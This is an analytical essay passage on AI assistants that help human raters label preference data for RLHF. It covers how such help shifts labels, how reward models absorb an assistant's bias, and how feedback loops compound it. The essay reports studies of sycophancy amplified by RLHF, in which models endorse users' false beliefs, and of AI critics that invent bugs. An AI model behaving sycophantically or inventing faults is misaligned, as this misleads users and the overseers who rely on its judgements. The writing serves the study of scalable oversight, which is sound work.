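Courts face the same difficulty when they decide whether a chemical caused one person's illness. According to Tian and Pearl, they have often held the producer responsible if exposure more than doubles the risk, because the exposure is then more likely than not to have caused the illness. The panel raises the share of B labels from 40 to 67 per cent, which is less than double. Under the courts' rule, a developer could say that each B label was probably the rater's own, although 400 in every 1,000 B labels would have been A without the panel. The effect was larger in New York, where GPT-4's suggestions roughly doubled the share of its labels that won a majority. About half of those majorities, or more, would not have existed without the suggestions.

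### The judgement the rater would have made alone

The calculation shows how often the panel changed a label, but not which label was right to record. If a rater would have chosen A without the panel but chose B with it, either preference could be called the rater's own. The most obvious view is that A is the real one, because the developer asked for a person's reaction and the panel interfered with it.

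This view is strongest where raters are supposed to speak for the public, the role that Coyne calls authority. He doubts that a lone rater has this authority, and says it would have to come from a random or representative group whose guidance the designers agree to follow. He compares such a group to a "mini-legislature", and argues that designers destroy its independence if they select members who agree with them or overrule those who don't. An assistant that the developer built and instructed could have the same effect even if the designers overruled no one. If a hundred raters matched the population in age, politics and religion, their labels would still lean towards whatever the assistant recommended.

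Coyne uses the word "misattribution" for a related problem, in which a developer's public account of its human feedback doesn't match how the process works. He warns that this allows "responsibility laundering". By saying that it deferred to people's judgement, a developer can appear less responsible for what its model does while keeping most of the control. A developer using assisted labels could easily do this by accident.

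But people do not always prefer the judgement they would have made alone. A rater might choose B because it mentions a legal right to leave, and then learn that no such right exists. Most people would then be annoyed to see their first choice recorded as what they really wanted. An unassisted judgement avoids the assistant's influence, but it also lacks any facts the assistant could have supplied.

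### What the rater would endorse after good advice

An alternative is to count a preference as someone's own, whatever its origin, if they would stand by it after good advice. Many philosophers think about autonomy in roughly this way. Harry Frankfurt's account of free will depends on whether people want to have the desires that move them, and gives no special status to unprompted desires. The economist John Harsanyi held that the preferences that count morally are those a person would have with all the relevant facts and the most careful reasoning. If this view is right, a rater who reads the panel, thinks it over and sticks with B has given their own preference.

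Philosophers have long worried about sincere endorsements that circumstances have produced. Jon Elster's example is the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. This is an adaptive preference, one formed to fit the available options. The fox may endorse his opinion of the grapes wholeheartedly, so endorsement alone can't make it autonomous. John Christman proposed testing whether the person would still accept the preference if they saw how it had come about.

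A labelling platform could produce adaptive preferences on a small scale. Suppose raters have to type a reason whenever they disagree with the panel, and their pay depends on speed. Some may come to believe that the panel is nearly always right because they only have time to agree with it. A developer could apply Christman's test by telling them that the panel recommended A to half of their colleagues, and that about half of all raters follow it whichever option it recommends. Someone who still prefers B after hearing this has a much stronger claim that the preference is their own than someone who has only clicked "confirm".

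Without such a test, endorsement is weak evidence of a rater's preference. People in the choice blindness experiments gave reasons for answers they had rejected a minute earlier. The endorsement may also fade. Simon (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were reaching a decision, but the shifts had disappeared a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. So it would be better to ask raters after a break, rather than straight after the click, whether they stand by B.

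The followers are the hardest case because each of them would choose A after one panel and B after the other, and would probably endorse either choice. If endorsement makes a preference genuine, these raters have two genuine preferences that contradict each other, and the developer chooses which one to record by choosing what the panel recommends. Someone who holds the endorsement view can reply that endorsement counts only when the advice is good. That reply works when the advice contains something the rater can check, since an assistant can't truthfully quote a rule both for and against the same claim, but it fails when the advice is only "B is better", because the good and bad panels then differ only in their verdicts.

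Being strict about endorsement has a drawback too, because it lets a developer dismiss inconvenient judgements as not truly the rater's own. Some writers on adaptive preferences have the same concern about well-meaning outsiders who decide that oppressed people don't know what they want.

### Preferences that form when someone asks

Both views assume that the rater already had a preference, which the panel revealed, improved or overrode. Often there may have been none. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* begins with a story about three baseball umpires. The first calls balls and strikes as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says that "they ain't nothing till I call them". The evidence Slovic reviews supports the third umpire's view, since it shows that people often form a preference in the course of being asked for it.

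His main evidence is preference reversals. In a Las Vegas casino, he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered gamblers pairs of bets. In one pair, a safe bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and a long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79. People chose the two about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price they would accept for each bet, 87 per cent of those who had chosen the safe bet asked more for the long shot. People seem to start from the possible winnings when they set a price, but to focus more on the chances when they choose. Economists trying to discredit the finding raised the stakes and ruled out 13 other explanations, and still found reversals. Others eventually eliminated them, but only in markets with repeated trials, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, conditions that raters rarely work under.

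Hill (2008), in *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, concludes that if people construct their preferences, the process used to elicit them matters. For an assisted label, that process includes the panel.

Ghafouri and colleagues brought this research to RLHF. They call an answer from someone who has no opinion a non-attitude, and one that the rater forms on the spot a constructed preference. A third kind, the measurement artefact, comes from a fault in the task or a misreading of it. Only the fourth, a genuine preference, gives developers the signal they usually assume they are getting. To tell these apart, the researchers propose checking whether a judgement survives changes that shouldn't matter:

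| Check | What the researcher does | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Over time | Shows the same item again later | A non-attitude |
| Across wordings | Rephrases the item without changing its meaning | A constructed preference |
| Across orders | Swaps the positions of the two responses | Little effort, or anchoring |
| Across items | Compares answers to different questions about the same value | No coherent or settled position |

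They applied the first check to PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three different scores: 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers found 44 cases in which one person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 of these (57 per cent) as non-attitudes, 14 (32 per cent) as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. The classification was a matter of judgement, and the percentages apply only to these conflicting ratings, not to human feedback in general.

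Rewording requests also affected scores. In a second dataset, raters scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were, including three pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues judged to have the same meaning. Scores within a pair differed by more than 30 points in 17 per cent of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a more technical version about suppressing automatic shutdown.

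Their figure of 18.6 per cent for flipped verdicts on harm is less secure. It comes from that second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which contains 150 prompts and ratings from 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority. When they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, the verdict flipped for 17 prompts (11 per cent). When they drew only from the less consistent half, it flipped for 11 prompts. Together, the counts make 28, or 18.7 per cent, so the published figure seems to combine them. Li and colleagues had also chosen mostly borderline prompts, where a few votes can change the majority.

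The filter may have removed some careful raters. It measured how much each person's scores varied among prompts on the same topic, compared with how much they varied overall. But prompts on one topic can differ a lot in how harmful they are. A rater who scored everything about self-harm at 95 would count as consistent, while one who scored mild requests lower than dangerous ones might not. This could be why the consistent raters judged prompts 13 points more harmful on average. The repeated "Hello" is better evidence of missing preferences, because it gave raters nothing to distinguish.

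If raters have no settled preference, the counterfactual calculation needs a different reading. When 60 per cent of raters choose A when judging alone, 60 in every 100 might firmly prefer A, or all 100 might be wavering, each with a 60 per cent chance of picking A on any given occasion. If they are all wavering, 40 per cent of the A labels would change to B if the raters judged the pair again alone, even if the panel had no effect. The difference between groups would still measure the panel's effect on the percentages, but there would often be no fact about what a particular rater "would have chosen".

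The consistency checks can show that something stable is producing the labels, but not that it is the rater. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the checks miss people who always interpret "helpful" in an unusual way. This limitation matters more once raters have help, because the checks would also miss people who always follow the assistant. If the panel recommends B today, next week and after a rewording, these raters will choose B each time and appear to have a genuine preference. The translators whose scores became more repeatable when they worked from highlighted errors may be an example.

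A person who gives inconsistent labels may still have a preference that a label can get wrong. The person who scored the two reactor prompts at 100 and 0 was surely not indifferent to a nuclear accident. More likely, they didn't realise what suppressing automatic shutdown would do, and an assistant that explained the jargon would have helped them apply the stable values they already had. Even a preference that varies can contain information. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that someone who picks A in three contexts out of four has a weak preference for A, and that a developer can defend training on it.

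### When the label is correct anyway

A practical developer might think that if B is the better answer, it doesn't matter whether the rater, the assistant or a coin flip produced the label.

This is mostly right for factual labels. A label is factual if it would be true or false whoever gave it, such as "this sentence misstates the law". An evaluative label, such as "this answer is kinder", depends on what someone cares about or how they weigh it. Coyne adds that a label can also be evidence of what a community thinks, which is a fact about people. This third possibility is easy to confuse with the other two.

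He concludes from this distinction that when raters report on an objective fact, agreement between them is a good sign, and a developer can reasonably reduce their answers to a single yes or no. When they represent what a population prefers, he says, there is no reason to expect agreement, and the developer should keep the percentages. In the running example, a correct survey of preferences would show 60 per cent for A. With the panel, the result is 82 or 33 per cent. Each label might look sensible to a reviewer, but the dataset would still be wrong by more than 20 points. The raters would also agree more often when the panel recommended A, so a developer who judged quality by agreement would count the error as an improvement.

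If nothing independent of people's judgements makes B better than A, someone who calls B "correct" must be relying on somebody's judgement, here probably the assistant's. Coyne's extension model avoids this problem by naming the designers' own views as the standard. The InstructGPT paper openly states that the researchers were aligning the model to their own preferences, and that they used 75 per cent agreement with themselves as a soft cutoff when choosing labellers. Using an assistant would be legitimate in that case, provided nobody described the result as what the public wanted.

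### A fact, a taste and a conflict of values

The four views give different results depending on what the assistant contributes. Suppose that answer B assures the user that his employer must by law grant three months' leave. The assistant quotes the rule, which leaves the decision to the employer, and a rater who had leaned towards B switches to A. The unassisted judgement is a poor guide here because it rested on a false belief. The rater can check the quotation and would be glad to have seen it. Following the assistant is not a problem either, since an honest assistant couldn't have quoted a rule saying the opposite. Correctness is the right standard for the claim about the law. But the label "A is better" also depends on how much the law matters, which the assistant left the rater to decide, because a trial period might still be the best idea if the employer is likely to agree.

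Now suppose that both answers give the same advice, A warmly and B briskly, and the panel rates B as better written. The rater learns only what the panel prefers. Endorsing B would mean little, since the rater would have had just as much reason to endorse A if the panel had preferred A. There is also no independent standard for choosing between them unless the developer wants to enforce a house style, in which case the label records the developer's taste. If the aim is to learn what people like, the label should be the rater's unassisted judgement. A rater who doesn't care about the difference should be able to record a tie, because a label of B would record only the panel's preference.

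The hardest case is a conflict of values. Suppose A puts the user's ambitions first and B puts the father's needs first, and the panel offers one argument, that the user can find another job but not another father. This persuades the rater to pick B. People often discover what they value by hearing an argument, and without the panel the rater might have chosen A only because the father's side hadn't occurred to them. That less reflective choice hardly seems more authentic. But an equally honest panel could have pointed out that the father might hate to be the reason for such a sacrifice. If the rater would have picked A after reading that argument instead, they have not yet weighed the two considerations against each other.

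The rater's endorsement is the best standard for conflicts like this, but only after they have seen a serious case for each side. If they still choose B, that preference is worth recording as their own, even if an assistant wrote both arguments. If they side with whichever argument came last, they haven't settled the question, and the developer shouldn't record the choice as though they had. If the panel gave only one argument, the developer can't treat the rater's agreement as a considered view. The unassisted judgement is then the safer record, though it may be shallow.

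Most preference labels combine all three kinds of judgement in one click. A rater comparing A with B may be checking a claim about leave, reacting to the tone and taking a side on what children owe their parents. Coyne's main recommendation is to divide annotation into separate dimensions and treat each according to what the raters are there for. A form could ask about accuracy with the assistant's evidence on screen, about tone with the panel off, and about the conflict of values only after showing both arguments. This would take longer and cost more, and raters might not separate the questions as neatly as the form does. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest giving raters an "unsure" option, with no penalty for using it. When a panel is on screen, raters who have no preference could then choose "unsure" instead of the assistant's preference.

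## What reward models learn from assisted labels

Developers train reward models on thousands of labels, so random mistakes in the labels largely average out. An assistant's influence on some of those labels may not, because everyone who judges a pair sees the same advice.

### Random mistakes and a shared lean

When raters work alone, 60 per cent of them prefer answer A to the question about the job and the ageing father. In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two answers' rewards is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. A reward model trained on these raters should therefore score A higher by ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41.

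Suppose raters record the wrong answer by mistake one time in five. A then gets 56 per cent of the labels: 48 points from raters who prefer A and record it correctly, and 8 from raters who prefer B but record A. The gap shrinks to 0.24, but A would stay ahead at any error rate below half, and with enough labels the reward model would learn the right order.

Now suppose nobody slips, but everyone sees the panel recommend B. If this again triples the odds of choosing B, the odds of choosing A fall to 0.5 and the gap becomes −0.69. The reward model learns to score B above A, and extra labels only make that estimate more precise.

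The same reasoning covers a whole dataset. Let r be the reward that describes the raters' own choices, and a the reward that describes the assistant's. If the assistant's output shifts a rater's log-odds by k times the difference between its own rewards, then

$$\ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = (r_A - r_B) + k(a_A - a_B) = (r_A + k\,a_A) - (r_B + k\,a_B)$$

The right-hand side is again a difference between two rewards, so the assisted labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with r + ka in place of r. A reward model fitted to enough of them recovers the raters' reward plus k times the assistant's. A developer who checked the model's fit to the labels would find nothing wrong.

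A panel that only names a winner is cruder than this. It triples the odds that raters choose the named answer, whether the assistant rates the two answers nearly equal or very different. No set of rewards can reproduce that perfectly. If the assistant ranks A above B and B above C, the rewards would add up to a two-shift lead for A over C, but raters comparing A with C see only one recommendation. The formula is still a fair approximation for close pairs. If raters would otherwise be evenly split, and the assistant names each answer as often as its own rewards imply, tripling the odds corresponds to a k of about 0.5.

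*ABC-Align* (2026) simulates both kinds of error. Its simulated annotators add a new random error to every comparison, while its "biased teacher" adds a fixed bias to the true reward. A stronger bias makes more of the teacher's labels contradict the true reward.

A lean can also matter when raters see the panel for only some of the labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes a mixture in which a fraction f of the labels shifts by δ, so the average shifts by f times δ. A panel recommending B lowers A's share by about 27 points, so B overtakes A once more than three in eight labels come from raters who saw that panel.

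The paper distinguishes this shift from a loss of precision. In its example, 1,000 raters work in clusters of 200, and answers within a cluster have a correlation of 0.1. These raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the average less certain but doesn't shift it. A developer who corrected only for the smaller effective sample would get wider error bars, but the average would still be wrong.

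### More raters, and more test data

Collecting several opinions on each pair doesn't remove the lean either. If raters decide independently after reading the panel, a majority vote favours A this often:

| Raters per pair | No panel | Panel recommends B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 33% |
| 5 | 68% | 21% |
| 25 | 85% | 4% |

A larger group of raters gives a more reliable estimate of what most raters will say under the same conditions. Most will say A without the panel and B with it.

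Developers normally check a reward model on comparisons held out of training. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends this, along with checks of calibration and of how the trained system behaves, because a raw reward has no absolute meaning. But the check fails if raters labelled the test pairs with the same assistance. On the pair about the father, a reward model that ranks B first agrees with 67 per cent of assisted test labels, while one that learned the raters' own preference for A would agree with 33 per cent. On unassisted labels, the two would score 40 and 60 per cent. A developer who tested on assisted labels would therefore keep the wrong model, for the same reason that the parsers and GPT-4 looked better when judged against labels based on their own suggestions.

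### Wu's flipped labels

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu tested how wrong labels affect a reward model by adding them deliberately. The training data were 160,800 comparisons from the Anthropic dataset that also supplied the pairs for the choice blindness experiment. Wu randomly swapped the winner and loser in 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50 per cent of them and left 8,552 test pairs unchanged. Wu then trained two language models on each version, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about two billion), repeating every run five times for DeBERTa and three times for Gemma.

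Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model scores the recorded winner higher, dropped by only 0.9 percentage points when 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. DeBERTa stayed above 61 per cent with 30 per cent wrong, and fell to chance only at 50 per cent, where the labels contain no information. The reward margin, the average gap between the winner's score and the loser's, shrank much faster. A curve fitted to the results shows it halving when 16.3 per cent of the labels were wrong for DeBERTa and 32.6 per cent for Gemma.

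Wu concludes that standard accuracy misses the damage. The halved margin is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because some of the shrinkage follows mathematically from flipping labels. If nine in ten raters prefer a response, its ideal margin is 2.20. If 16 per cent of the labels are then flipped at random, a model that fits them perfectly would have a margin of 1.22 and still rank the two responses correctly.

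With 10 per cent of labels swapped, DeBERTa ordered 11 per cent of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Accuracy changed little because roughly six pairs in a hundred went from right to wrong and five from wrong to right. Retraining without swapping any labels would probably have reordered a few pairs too.

Wu also swapped 30 per cent of the labels selectively, choosing either the pairs with the largest reward margins or those with the smallest. The results for DeBERTa were very different:

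| Labels swapped | Test pairs ordered differently |
|---|---|
| 10%, at random | 11% |
| 30%, at random | 20% |
| 30%, the clearest pairs | 23% |
| 30%, the closest pairs | 40% |
| 50%, at random | 44% |

Reversing the closest pairs did nearly as much damage as randomizing the whole dataset, and Gemma showed the same pattern. Wu's explanation is that reward models learn disproportionately from close pairs. This is a little surprising, since training updates are largest for labels that the current rewards make unlikely, such as a reversed label on a clear pair. The experiment is worth repeating on another dataset.

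Wu used best-of-N selection to test whether a damaged reward model makes worse choices. In this method, a language model writes N answers and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. Another Gemma model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each damaged reward model chose from 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64, and the reward model trained on the original labels then scored the choices. Choosing from more answers should give a better result, but the gain shrank as corruption increased. At 50 per cent corruption the gain disappeared, and the reward model did no better than a random pick. The scores it gave its chosen answers still rose with N, as they would for any scorer, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually greater than the highest of two, even if the numbers are meaningless.

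As the labels became less informative, the models relied more on length. Reward models seem to use easily detected features to make up for what the labels don't teach them. The correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30 per cent of them swapped. Even with 50 per cent swapped, longer responses tended to score higher.

### What random flips leave out

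Other experiments also found that reward learning tolerates a good deal of random error. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6 per cent of 300,000 labels were wrong, and the learning trend found with perfect labels persisted. The paper suggests that extra comparisons are needed for the noise to average out. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with some labels replaced by random ones. The model scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, with a quarter of the labels random, and 0.757 with half random. Replacing half the labels with random ones makes fewer of them wrong than flipping half would, since a random label is often right by chance.

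The same model was also robust to what *Beyond Binary Preferences* calls "systematic shift noise", so a systematic error isn't always harmful. For example, an error that makes every preference look stronger doesn't necessarily change which response is preferred. An assistant's bias does harm when it favours some responses over others for the wrong reasons.

Wu's random flips imitate lost information. They favour no kind of answer, and they made the reward models less confident. As corruption increased, confident correct rankings became rarer, but confident wrong ones did not become more common. A consistent bias towards one kind of answer could easily produce confident wrong rankings. In the running example, the panel turns a lead of 0.41 for A into a lead of 0.69 for B, so the margin grows. A developer who had read Wu's results and watched for a shrinking margin would take the larger margin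 as a good sign. Wu found that statistical tests could detect even 10 per cent corruption, but the tests required several trained models or a reference known to be clean. Few developers will have a clean reference if every rater uses the panel.

The selective swaps are closer to assisted labelling. A panel that triples the odds of a rater choosing the answer it favours can reverse the majority's choice only if fewer than three-quarters of raters would have agreed without it. It therefore reverses only fairly close pairs, and reversing close pairs did the most damage in Wu's experiment. But Wu reversed them regardless of what the answers contained, whereas an assistant would reverse them to match its own preferences.

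### From a small tilt to a changed model

Reinforcement learning can turn a slight preference in the labels into a large change in behaviour. If λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting point, the ideal result is

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\; e^{(r_A - r_B)/\lambda}$$

where π₀ is the probability that the model gave an answer before training and π the probability afterwards. An extra reward gap of Δ multiplies the odds by e^(Δ/λ). *Rater State Bias* gives the example of a preference that moves from 50 to 53 per cent, which widens the reward gap by only 0.12. With a λ of 0.1, that would more than triple the odds that the trained model gives the favoured answer. The panel's tripled odds would become ninefold with a λ of 0.5. These values are only for illustration, and real training never reaches the ideal result exactly.

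In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this process for sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes even when it is false. They pair responses that agree with a user's mistake with responses that correct it, and average the log-odds that raters prefer agreement over all such pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters' choices, a positive average means that the reward model will score agreement higher on average. Gentle optimisation then makes agreement more common. This may not happen even if raters favour agreement in most pairs, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many weak preferences for agreement.

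The researchers then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a response. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The responses that agreed scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

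The proof holds regardless of why raters favour certain kinds of answer. If an assistant always favours answers with a concrete next step, and raters partly follow it, the reward model will overvalue next steps just as it would if the raters had that preference themselves. A model trained on that reward will then offer next steps more often, including to people who wanted to think aloud. Training can have this effect only where the model's answers vary, so a model that already ends every answer with a next step can't do so more often.

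### The assistant's own tastes

This matters more because assistants have consistent preferences. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, found that language models used as judges favour models trained on text from a source related to the judge. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers. The large models then judged the students against one another.

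The preference leakage score compares a student's win rate under its own teacher with the average under both teachers. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60 per cent and Gemini gives that student 40, the average is 50 and GPT-4o's figure is 20 per cent higher. The score averages this excess over the two students. For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, it depended on how the judge was related to the model that produced the training data:

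| Relation between the judge and the source of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model, which wrote the training answers | 23.6% |
| Source model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |
| Same model, which supplied only preference labels | 5.2% |

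The last row is the most relevant to RLHF, and its score is much lower than the first row's. In that version, the students learned first from human-written answers and then from the large model's choices between pairs of responses. Students evidently pick up more of a model's preferences from its writing than from its choices. A rater who sees the model's choices but doesn't always follow them would presumably pass on even less of those preferences. The effect also varies between models, and was close to zero when Li and colleagues paired GPT-4o with Llama.

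The judges don't seem to have favoured their students' answers because they recognised them. When asked to identify their own student's answers, they did about as well as guessing. But a small trained classifier could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82.4 per cent of the time, so the students had picked up recognisable patterns. In one comparison, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage score from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent, and removing their formatting cut it to 9.8. The bias was weakest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and stronger on subjective ones, where raters also have the least to check an assistant's advice against.

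Those models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. In ordinary RLHF, an assistant's bias toward a related model's style could also partly cancel out. Both responses usually come from the model in training, so the assistant may favour their style equally, and only the difference between the rewards it gives them affects the label. The bias matters when one response has more of the favoured style, or when a project compares responses from different models or from people. *Alignment Tampering* warns that training can amplify an unwanted trait that accompanies a good one, because a label records which response is better but not why.

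### When the reward model guides the next assistant

A developer might use each round's reward model to guide the assistant that helps raters in the next round. Parts of such a loop already exist: the search platform described earlier showed raters an analysis written by the model in training. A toy calculation illustrates what could happen. Suppose each round produces

$$\text{new reward} = \text{rater's reward} + k\,(\text{old reward} + \text{bias})$$

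The bias here is something the assistant adds every time, such as a taste for its own style or an instruction in its prompt. With k at 0.5, the reward settles where the old and new values are equal:

$$R = h + 0.5(R + b) \quad\Rightarrow\quad R = 2h + b$$

where h is the rater's reward and b the bias. The final reward is twice the rater's plus the whole of the bias. For a pair in which raters put A ahead by 0.40 and the assistant's bias favours B by 1.00, A's lead changes as follows:

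| Round | No bias | Bias in the first assistant only | Bias in every assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, unassisted labels | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.63 | −0.13 |
| Eventually | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.20 |

If the developer removes a bias after the first round, its effect halves each round, leaving about 3 per cent after five rounds. The effect does not fade if the bias returns in every round. B is slightly behind after one round but ahead after two, so a developer who tested the assistant only once could miss the eventual result.

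Even without bias, the loop distorts the reward, because the assistant repeats raters' earlier opinions to them and the raters treat these as new evidence. A's lead in reward doubles, so the reward model predicts that 69 per cent of raters will prefer A when only 60 per cent do. The order of the answers stays correct, but doubling every reward has the same effect on training as halving the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

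The result depends heavily on k. At k = 0.8, the reward settles at five times the rater's reward plus four times the bias, and at k = 1 or above it never settles. Real raters might trust the assistant more as it came to agree with them, which would raise k, or ignore it once it gave them no new information, which would lower k.

### When the rater's error is the larger one

The discussion so far has treated the raters' unassisted reward as the right one to learn. When a question has a correct answer, this assumption can make the assistant's influence look worse than it is, because raters also share errors of their own. Shapira and colleagues trace sycophancy to people's own preferences and take this as support for feedback based on explicit rules or oversight by models, which might not inherit those preferences.

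Suppose q is the true quality of an answer, raters misjudge it by e, and the assistant misjudges it by d. The assisted reward is then

$$(q + e) + k(q + d) = (1 + k)\left[\,q + \frac{e + kd}{1 + k}\,\right]$$

The factor in front affects only how confident the reward model is. The error inside the brackets is a weighted average of the raters' error and the assistant's. With k at 0.5, the raters' error has a weight of two-thirds and the assistant's has a weight of one-third. If raters overrate agreeable answers by 0.6, an assistant with no error of its own reduces the average to 0.4. An assistant that underrates them by 0.6 reduces it to 0.2, because the errors partly cancel. But an assistant that overrates them by 1.2 increases it to 0.8.

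Majority voting magnifies the effect of good advice as well as bad. If A is the better answer and the panel recommends it, a majority of five raters picks A 96 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent unaided. Over many pairs as close as this one, the panel's advice would improve the majority verdict if that advice were right more than about 63 per cent of the time. Matters of taste have no right answer, so an assistant that moves raters away from their own preferences isn't correcting an error.

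Assistants may also share the raters' errors, since developers train many of them on human preferences. In the limiting case of the loop, the assistant has only the information its reward model learned from earlier raters' labels, and it adds no bias. The reward then settles at 2q + 2e, so the raters' error is as large relative to quality as it was at the start. To reduce that error, the assistant needs information that the labels didn't contain, such as what the law on leave requires.

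## When assistance improves oversight and when the human adds nothing

Raters working alone often lack that kind of information. In the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, they misjudged about one sentence in four even with web access. If a developer removes the assistant, the reward model learns from the raters' own errors instead.

Shah and colleagues expect oversight to become harder as the gap in ability between an AI system and its overseers widens, especially when the AI works at machine speed and scale. Their approach therefore doesn't rely purely on human overseers. But a person and an AI together may judge no better than the AI alone. The rater would then add only cost, and the dataset would attribute judgements to a person that the AI could have made alone.

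### OpenAI's code critic

In an influential early test of AI help for raters, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to point out faults in code that ChatGPT had written (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). To get examples with known faults, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each bug as if they had found it in a code review. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these rankings to train the critic with RLHF.

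Contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of cases when the code contained ChatGPT's own mistakes. The human critics had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each answer, but they made fewer comments than the model and sometimes didn't know the software library involved.

The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. In another test, contractors started from a form the critic had filled in, and could delete, edit or add comments. These teams wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, but not more comprehensive than the critic's. They reported fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the critic, though more than people alone. Contractors often deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own, so the AI did most of the searching and the person mostly removed false alarms.

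The researchers then ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had marked "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24 per cent of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw no critique rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6 per cent of the time.

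Unaided raters had probably let many faults through, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable. The 24 per cent covers only answers that the critic had flagged. The people who confirmed the faults had just read its critique, and some may have been deferring to it.

McAleese and colleagues evaluated the critiques rather than the models that a developer would train on the resulting labels, because repeating the whole training process was too expensive. They warn that critics might remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and that consistent new biases in the labels could make RLHF less effective.

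*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests when a critique is likely to help. The study used AI judges on programming problems and logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In three of the five pairings of strong and weak models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with giving the judge only the proposer's output, mainly because judges endorsed fewer wrong answers.

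In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked much less once a critic was involved. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and no human judges took part, but there is a familiar risk that a rater will stop checking because an assistant has commented.

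### Routing by the AI's confidence

Jain and colleagues looked for a way to combine people and an AI that would outperform either alone. They trained Gemini 1.5 Pro to split a sentence into factual claims, search the web, select quotations, reason about each claim and give a verdict. The test set had 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Three specially trained raters had labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated their majority verdict as correct.

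The AI judged 87.7 per cent of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1 per cent for individual crowd workers and 80.6 per cent for their majority votes. A developer who had to choose one judge for all the sentences would therefore have chosen the AI.

The AI was much less reliable on some sentences than on others, however, and the researchers could use its confidence to predict which. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with the most common verdict. If 20 of 33 remaining runs called a sentence accurate, for example, the confidence was 61 per cent. Higher confidence generally meant higher accuracy.

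This made it possible to divide the work. The researchers accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62 per cent and used the crowd's majority vote for the other 280 sentences. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5 per cent of the time and the crowd 71.3 per cent. The improvement equals the share of sentences sent to people multiplied by their advantage on those sentences:

$$0.877 + \frac{280}{1918}\,(0.713-0.605) \approx 0.893$$

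Routing therefore raised accuracy to 89.3 per cent. The same figures imply that the AI was right on about 92 per cent of the remaining 1,638 sentences and the crowd on about 82 per cent, so letting people overrule the AI there would have made the labels worse. Routing also keeps recorded authorship accurate, as long as the dataset lists the AI as the judge of the sentences it decided.

The researchers next gave raters the AI's search results and selected quotations for the 280 uncertain sentences, but not its reasoning or verdict. The raters' majority vote was then right on 84.5 per cent of these sentences, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3 per cent.

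These gains may be smaller elsewhere. The researchers chose the 62 per cent threshold using the same sentences they measured the result on. The round with quotations was also open to people who had taken part earlier, so some raters had more practice. In a later round, practised raters reached 90.3 per cent with routing and no assistance, so practice could explain much of the apparent benefit of the quotations.

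### Evidence and verdicts

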